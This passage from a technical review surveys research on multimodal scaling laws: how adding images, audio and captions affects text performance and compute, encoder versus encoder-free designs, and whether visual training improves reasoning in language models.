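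The formula keeps S constant while the penalty shrinks towards zero, so whenever S is positive, a large enough model must cross the barrier. This is an assumption about large models, and the fit to small ones can't confirm it. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) also points out that adding plain text to a set of captioned images lowers the share of data that pairs an image with words but increases the total amount of data. Several earlier studies added text this way, so they can't show how much the pairing itself matters.

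Khandelwal and colleagues let the effect differ in each direction. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given token. The parameters that process a token are called active parameters, and they largely determine how much compute training takes. The largest model had 8.3 billion parameters, of which 2.6 billion were active.

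Adding audio did almost no harm to the learning of text or images. Text and images interfered with each other, and images interfered strongly with audio. Adding images is therefore a bigger drawback for a developer who wants a model that understands speech than for one who only cares about text. For text and images, the best use of extra compute was to increase model size and data together, while for audio a larger model helped more than extra recordings.

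### Reusing trained networks

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, mostly with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, to compare designs with and without an image encoder. As compute grew, both designs improved at nearly the same rate. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters, the model without an encoder averaged 47.6% on five image question-answering tests, compared with 46.8% for the model with one.

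They call the version with an encoder late fusion, but they trained both versions from scratch, including the encoder. The result shows that a native model can work without an encoder, but not that developers should give up encoders they have already trained.

In a second experiment, Shukor and colleagues compared a native model with one that began as a language model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The native model caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. They think it may need up to 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and on web pages with pictures. That is still less than the other model's initial text training, so native training could be cheaper for a developer starting from scratch. A developer who already has a good language model would do better to reuse it.

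Tian, Li and colleagues (*NaViL*, 2025) found a larger disadvantage to starting from scratch. Their model trained from scratch needed over ten times as much data to reach the same loss as one that began with a trained language model, and it still wrote worse captions. They trained both models on noisy image captions from the web, which are a poor source for learning a language. Shukor and colleagues' training data also included plain text and whole documents, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

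NaViL's developers call it natively multimodal, but it starts from a trained language model and then learns to process images. With 2.4 billion active parameters, it averaged 67.1 on seven multimodal benchmarks, against 67.0 for InternVL-2.5-2B, a late-fusion model built on the same language model. But NaViL scored higher on only two of the seven, one of them by 17.5 points. Without that benchmark, NaViL would average 65.3 and InternVL 68.0. On seven other tests of questions about images, NaViL averaged 75.1 and InternVL 76.5. Joint training can come close to late fusion at this size, but these scores don't show that it works better.

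Tian and colleagues also varied the size of the image encoder from 75 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With a fixed language model, each increase helped less than the last. Larger language models benefited from larger encoders, so the researchers recommend enlarging the two together.

The advantage of a trained encoder may disappear in larger models. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models that used a pre-trained encoder to models that received raw patches. Both did equally well on text. On multimodal data, at the largest budget tested, the models with an encoder needed 62% as much compute to reach the same loss. But the gap narrowed as compute increased, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 10²². Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model, took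 about 10²⁵ FLOPs to train.

The crossover should come earlier for science questions and charts, which depend mostly on language and reasoning, and much later for captions and for reading text in images. Chen and colleagues also kept the encoder at a fixed size. If Tian and colleagues are right that larger language models benefit from larger encoders, enlarging both could postpone the crossover.

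Chen and colleagues also found a likely reason why models without an encoder start so slowly. The loss covers only text, so a model learns to process images only as far as they help it predict words. At first its image vectors are useless and it mostly ignores them. Later, the loss drops suddenly. During that drop, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 22% to 65% in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. A trained encoder avoids this stage because it supplies useful vectors from the beginning.

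### What images cost in text performance

Training on images uses compute that could have gone to text. Wu and colleagues, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, measured this trade-off in mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch without an image encoder. The models came in six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Each model's training data contained 250 billion tokens of text plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of multimodal data (captioned images and documents with pictures).

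They recorded the loss on plain text separately from the loss on the words in the multimodal data, and worked out the best model size for each:

best model size ∝ C^a

best number of tokens ∝ C^(1 − a)

C is the compute spent on that kind of data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a is about 0.5, so model size and data grow equally. Wu and colleagues found higher values, which favour larger models:

| Kind of data | a | Model size, for 10× compute | Tokens, for 10× compute |
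|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | about 0.65 | 4.5× | 2.2× |
| Multimodal, 0.1 tokens per text token | 0.686 | 4.9× | 2.1× |
| Multimodal, 0.3 tokens per text token | 0.622 | 4.2× | 2.4× |

The value for text hardly changed with the mixture, but for multimodal data the balance moved towards more tokens as its share of the mixture rose. A single network can't be the ideal size for both kinds of data, but the exponents are close enough that a developer wouldn't lose much by compromising.

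Wu and colleagues then calculated how much extra compute a mixed run needs to match a text-only run on text. Suppose the text-only run costs 100 units. Keeping the same model and adding 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token raises the cost to 130. To find out whether all 30 extra units are necessary, they fitted

text loss = E + (K/C)^β

C is now the compute spent on text tokens. E and β are the same for every mixture, and only K varies. Two runs therefore have the same text loss when K/C is the same, so the text compute a mixture needs to reach a given text loss is proportional to its K.

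With 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, K was 0.899 times its text-only value. If the text-only run needs 100 units, the mixed run needs 89.9 for text and 0.3 × 89.9, or 27.0, for multimodal data. The total is 116.9 units, about 17% more than the text-only run but well below the 130 it would need if K had stayed the same.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | K, relative to text only | Compute needed to match text-only loss | Compute with all text tokens kept |
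|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 104.7 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 109.8 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 116.9 | 130 |

The mixed run needs less text because training on multimodal data also improves the model's performance on plain text. In the last row, 27 units of multimodal training replace about 10 units of text training, so each multimodal unit replaces about 0.37 units of text training, compared with about 0.5 in the first row. Each further addition of multimodal data therefore improves text performance less.

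Some of this benefit may come from the text in captions and illustrated documents rather than from the images. Training on the same documents with the images removed would show how much the images contributed. The rule also assumes that the developer can choose the best model size for each budget, so it doesn't guarantee that a model of a given size will recover its text loss.

This result is more encouraging than the interference Khandelwal and colleagues found between text and images. Wu and colleagues' models may have had more of the network free for language because they only had to predict words, while Khandelwal and colleagues' models also had to predict image tokens.

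Adding multimodal data changed scores on 16 text benchmarks little when the models trained on the same amount of text. The largest model averaged 44.8% without multimodal data and 46.0% with the most. Four of the five smaller models scored up to 0.6 points lower with multimodal data. Differences this small mean little, because scores on individual benchmarks changed a lot during training. For example, the text-only model's score on Big-Bench Hard rose from 39.8% to 45.0% over its last 25 billion tokens.

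The clearest gain was on SpatialEval, which includes questions about mazes and maps described only in words. The largest model scored 36.0% when trained only on text and 41.4% with the most multimodal data. The text-only model had scored 40.3% one checkpoint earlier, though, so the final scores probably exaggerate the difference. Averaged over the last four checkpoints, the gain was 4 points, from 38.1% to 42.1%. Wu and colleagues say the gain widens with model size, but it was 9.1 points at 590 million active parameters, 0.4 at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion.

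Performance on images was still improving at the largest share of multimodal data tested. The largest model averaged 33.1% on 23 multimodal benchmarks with 25 billion multimodal tokens, 35.1% with 50 billion and 37.5% with 75 billion.

### Extending the results to frontier models

Wu and colleagues' largest run used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute and less than a thousandth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The 17% figure is a poor guide to runs as large as those because the researchers gave every mixture the same E and β, which assumes that the relative penalty for adding images is the same at every scale. If β were slightly different for the mixed runs, the penalty could grow or disappear in a much larger model, and their formula can't represent that change.

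The exponents are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues, some of them also at Tencent, estimate a at about 0.43 for text, while Wu and colleagues estimate 0.65. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 19 times as large by the first estimate and about 89 times as large by the second. The two teams measure model size slightly differently, but not enough to explain the gap.

Estimates for images disagree as well. Chen and colleagues found an exponent of 0.57 for multimodal data without an encoder. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found about 0.37 for vision, in models that aren't mixtures of experts and that also generate images. A low exponent means that the need for data grows quickly. They calculate that a model with a trillion parameters would need more image data and compute than developers currently use for language. Using a mixture of experts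 halved the gap between the exponents for images and text. Their multimodal model also matched a text-only one on text at every budget they tested.

Researchers have checked some of these laws on larger models, but not much larger ones. Shukor and colleagues predicted the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters to within about 0.6% on average. Khandelwal and colleagues tested theirs on three further runs, including one with a model of 12.6 billion parameters in total, and eight of their nine predictions were within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss of a trained language model, which jumped and didn't settle when they trained the model further on a mixture containing only 20% text. Developers who plan to add other media late may face the same problem.

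None of the models in Wu and colleagues' study was short of text, since each trained on its text only about once. The study therefore doesn't show whether a developer who has run out of good text would gain more from adding images than from repeating or rewriting the same documents. Testing this would require a small, fixed collection of text and a comparison of several ways to use the remaining compute, as in the experiments on rewriting.

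Frontier developers may already know the answer, but they keep their mixtures secret. Chen and colleagues' forecast would be easier to test in public. Two runs at a few times 10²² FLOPs, one with a trained encoder and one without, should show whether the curves cross.

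## Whether images improve reasoning in text, and text improves vision

A model trained on images can read a chart, find a button on a screen or help guide a robot. Hardly anyone disputes this, although for computer use developers also need tasks they can run many times from the same starting point. Some researchers also claim that learning from images and video makes a model better at reasoning in general, even about problems written in words. This second claim matters more to a developer who is short of text, because if it is true, video could make up for some of the missing text.

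### The grounding argument

The usual case for the second claim is that words get their meaning from the world, so a model has to learn about the world directly. The argument has four premises:

1. Good reasoning relies on knowing how space, objects and causes work.
2. Text gives an incomplete account of these, because people rarely write down what everybody can see.
3. Images and video contain what is missing, and a model can learn it from them.
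4. The model then uses this knowledge when it reasons in words.

Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read, and that text alone will therefore never produce human-level intelligence. The amount of raw data is a crude measure, because what a child sees is as repetitive as video. LeCun also doesn't think adding images to a language model would be enough. He wants a different kind of model that predicts, in abstract terms, how a scene will change. Experiments on multimodal language models therefore can't refute him, but they can test whether images improve the models developers already build.

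One objection to the second premise is that the people who wrote the text had seen the world, so a model might recover much of the world's structure from their descriptions. An objection to the fourth is that a model could learn a great deal from pictures but use that knowledge only when its input includes one.

### What text alone teaches about images

Language models that have never trained on images can write code that draws a scene with its objects in sensible places. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated which kinds of text teach this knowledge. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, connected each to an image encoder, and gave each the same short training on images. Most had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

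Text about code, maths and science helped most, and scores on 16 visual benchmarks kept rising until it made up about 75% of the mixture. Text describing how things look helped in small amounts, but adding more made little difference. The best mixture in a later search had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It scored 32.7%, only 2 points more than the worst.

Han and colleagues conclude that models learn to reason about images mainly from text, while perception depends more on the encoder and the training on images. Their largest experiment fits this less well. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Code, maths and academic text made up 50% of the first model's data and 27.5% of the second's. The first scored 38.6% on the visual tests and the second 37.3%. But the first model's lead was larger on the two groups of tests that mostly require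 perception (2.7 and 2.1 points) than on the two that require more reasoning (0.7 and 0.3 points).

The reasoning was also poor in absolute terms. A language model judged 4.5% of the small models' explanations of their answers sound when the training text contained no code reasoning, and 9.5% when it was all code reasoning.

### Predicting visual performance from text scores

Better language models also make better vision-language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, took 34 language models from seven families and trained over 150 vision-language models from them by late fusion, using the same encoder and image data. They combined the language models' scores on more than 200 text benchmarks into a single number, S, and fitted

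visual accuracy = A × S + (B0 − Bm × S) × ln D + P0

D is the number of multimodal training tokens, in billions, and P0 is a constant. A measures how strongly text ability carries over to images. The middle term, the gain from image data, shrinks as S rises.

For models with up to 8 billion parameters, the formula was off by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The team left two 72-billion-parameter models out of the fit, and the formula predicted their early accuracy to within 1.9 and 0.7 points.

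With the constants for models without instruction training, each doubling of the image data adds 1.1 points if S is 0, but only 0.8 if S is 0.6, a value close to that of the largest models. The evidence that strong models gain less from image data is weak, though, because removing this effect from the formula barely changed the error for the smaller models and raised it from 2.1 to 2.4 points for one of the two large ones.

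Some text abilities carried over better than others. Matching nested brackets and answering science questions had positive weights in the formula. Spotting the tense of a sentence had almost no weight, and some tests had negative weights. Li and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some models to particular text benchmarks. With over 200 tests and only 34 models, the weight of any single test is hard to interpret, although the team reports that the pattern held when they changed the set of tests.

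These are correlations between models that differ in many ways. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, provides a controlled comparison. The researchers trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of visual data and varied the amount of text from zero to 200 billion tokens. More text improved scores on every group of visual tests, as well as the quality of the images the model generated. *Beyond Language Modeling* also found that text helps vision, though the two teams share some members.

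### What captions and illustrated documents do for text

The same Meta and Oxford study also tested the reverse, adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text. Text scores fell slightly. The researchers mainly blame the captions, whose wording is very different from ordinary prose.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured the effect of captions separately from that of interleaved documents, which are web pages with pictures among the paragraphs. They trained language models on text, attached an image encoder, and continued training on mixtures of text and one kind of multimodal data. Their models had between 189 million and 3.5 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used 300 million. For a model of fixed size, the loss on text follows

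text loss = L0 + A × (text tokens + w × multimodal tokens)^(−α) + B0 × Φ × kR / (kR + 1 − R)

The exchange rate w is the value of a multimodal token in text tokens. The last term is a penalty for moving away from ordinary text. It depends on R, the multimodal share of the mixture, and Φ rises from zero towards one as training on the mixture continues.

For interleaved documents, w is 0.77, so they behave much like further text. For captions it is 0.44, and the penalty is also larger. The table shows the penalty that the fitted constants imply in the long run:

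| Multimodal share of the mixture | Penalty from interleaved documents | Penalty from captions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Captions therefore help a model learn text somewhat. Text contributes almost nothing to learning to predict captions, since a text token is worth only 0.013 of a caption token for that task. This can be consistent with the finding that text improves every kind of visual test, because answering a question about a picture is a different task from predicting a short web caption and also requires language and reasoning. In Liew and colleagues' experiments, a lower caption loss didn't reliably bring better scores on visual tests.

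The law can also help decide when to add images. If the amounts of text and captions are fixed, mixing them from the start gives the lowest text loss, while saving the captions for the end gives the lowest caption loss. A one-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when it trained on the mixture throughout, and 45.7% when the captions came only after a long text-only stage. With late captions, it scored about 0.3 points higher on each of two visual tests and did somewhat better on a third. The benefit of late captions for caption loss also shrank as models grew, so Liew and colleagues recommend mixing early. They warn that the law's exact constants may not apply to other data, and nobody has yet repeated the fit.

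*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also recommends adding images early, because visual scores fell the longer the researchers waited. However, they kept the total number of tokens fixed, so the models that started on images latest were trained on only a fifth as much visual data as those that started earliest. Better evidence comes from runs with equal amounts of visual training, in which models with a longer text-only stage paid less attention to the image.

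### Text scores with and without pictures

*More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched runs that either kept the images or blanked them out, to separate the effect of the images from that of the accompanying text. At every model size, the two kinds of run had nearly the same average score on 15 text benchmarks. The runs with images did better at coding, common sense and general understanding, but because the averages were so close, those gains must have been small or offset by losses elsewhere.

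The similar averages agree with the text results of *Beyond Language Modeling* and of Wu and colleagues, who saw a possible gain only on spatial problems. Several teams have found that images have little effect on general text ability, at least in models far smaller than commercial ones.

Even when images improve a model's text loss, grounding may not be the reason. In one experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, models trained on equal amounts of text and images and mostly had to learn to generate the images. Adding plain squares of colour lowered text perplexity by 0.21 and adding random noise lowered it by 0.18, while adding video raised it by 0.05 and adding real photographs raised it by 0.08. A plain square of colour can't teach a model anything about objects or causes, so some other effect of training on two kinds of data must explain the improvement.

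The network's design mattered more than the pictures. These models processed text and images in partly separate layers. When text and images shared every layer instead, even the plain squares raised text perplexity by 0.27.

### Visual representations in spatial reasoning

Average scores could hide an improvement on problems about space, where the grounding argument is most plausible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked inside ten multimodal models for signs of one. As a model processes a token, its internal state is a vector, h. They took the average state for text and the average state for images, and calculated the direction v from one to the other. They then removed that direction while the model worked on problems written only in words:

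new h = h − (h · v) × v

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction lowered accuracy on a test of following directions by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6 points. Removing random directions didn't have this effect. Eight other models showed a similar pattern, though not always on the same tests. A tenth model showed it only after the researchers calculated the direction differently.

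This is good evidence that these models use something related to vision when they reason about space. It doesn't show that they reason better as a result, because a text-only model might solve the same problems another way.

It also does not show that the representation came from images. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, had almost no effect, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that multimodal training had created it. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so there is no reason to expect the same direction to mean anything in LLaMA. The comparison is fairer for Qwen2.5-VL, which its developers built from a text-only model. Removing its direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B still hurt spatial reasoning 18.5 points more than logic. That model had apparently learned much of the same structure from text alone, as critics of the second premise would expect.

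The most direct evidence of a benefit comes from small models trained on artificial tasks. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained with meaningful images could handle longer sequences than any in their training data. Accuracy on these longer sequences dropped sharply for models trained on text alone or with noise in place of images, so the content of the images seems to have mattered. It is unknown whether this happens in large models trained on ordinary web data.

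### Reinforcement learning on text and on pictures

Training a model to reason in text often improves its reasoning about images. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral reports using text-only RL to train two models that already had image encoders. Their scores on most visual benchmarks held steady or rose. The largest reported gains included a 5% increase, to 70%, on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and a 12% increase, to 52.1%, on a harder version.

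Other teams have found much the same in Qwen and Gemma models, though they used imitation, either alone or with RL. The gains depend on the task. According to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on reasoning text improved at visual problems that require reasoning, but barely improved at simple factual questions about pictures.

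A vision-language model's perception can get worse as its reasoning improves. *VOLD* (2025) trained a Qwen vision-language model to reason, using a text-only model as its teacher. On the MMStar benchmark, its reasoning score rose from 53.5% to 55.9%, but its perception score fell from 58.4% to 54.4%. A model that learned to reason from images showed the same trade-off, so the lack of images in training probably wasn't the cause. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) also reports a loss of perception after text-only training, and recommends a smaller amount of training on audio and video afterward.

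There is much less evidence on whether RL with visual problems improves reasoning in text. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested models on the same problems as diagrams and as written descriptions with identical information. In this one study, RL on multimodal problems mainly improved perception in models that had already learned to reason from good written examples. Models without that preparation improved modestly on both the diagrams and the written descriptions.

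### Problems that video models can solve

Video models may be able to reason without words. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes how Veo 3, Google's video generator, solved visual problems it had not been specifically trained for. The researchers call this "chain-of-frames" because the model works towards a solution one frame at a time, as a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. They acknowledge that Veo 3 sometimes fails, and their examples show what it can do but not how often it succeeds.

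Mazes allow a stricter test, since a program can check whether a path is correct. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) introduces a benchmark with 7,920 videos of five kinds of maze, including three-dimensional ones and Sokoban puzzles. The mazes come in more than a dozen visual styles, which helps show whether a model has learned to find paths or can only handle mazes that look familiar.

Learning to draw a concept may not teach a model to answer questions about it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this with simple computer-generated scenes. The researchers removed a concept, such as "behind and to the right", from all the questions and captions a model trained on, but kept it in the pictures the model learned to generate. On questions about spatial relations or size, the model did almost as badly as one that had never seen the concept in training. It did slightly better at counting.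 Learning to draw colours and shapes didn't help the model answer questions about them at first either, but it did speed up learning once the model was given some examples.
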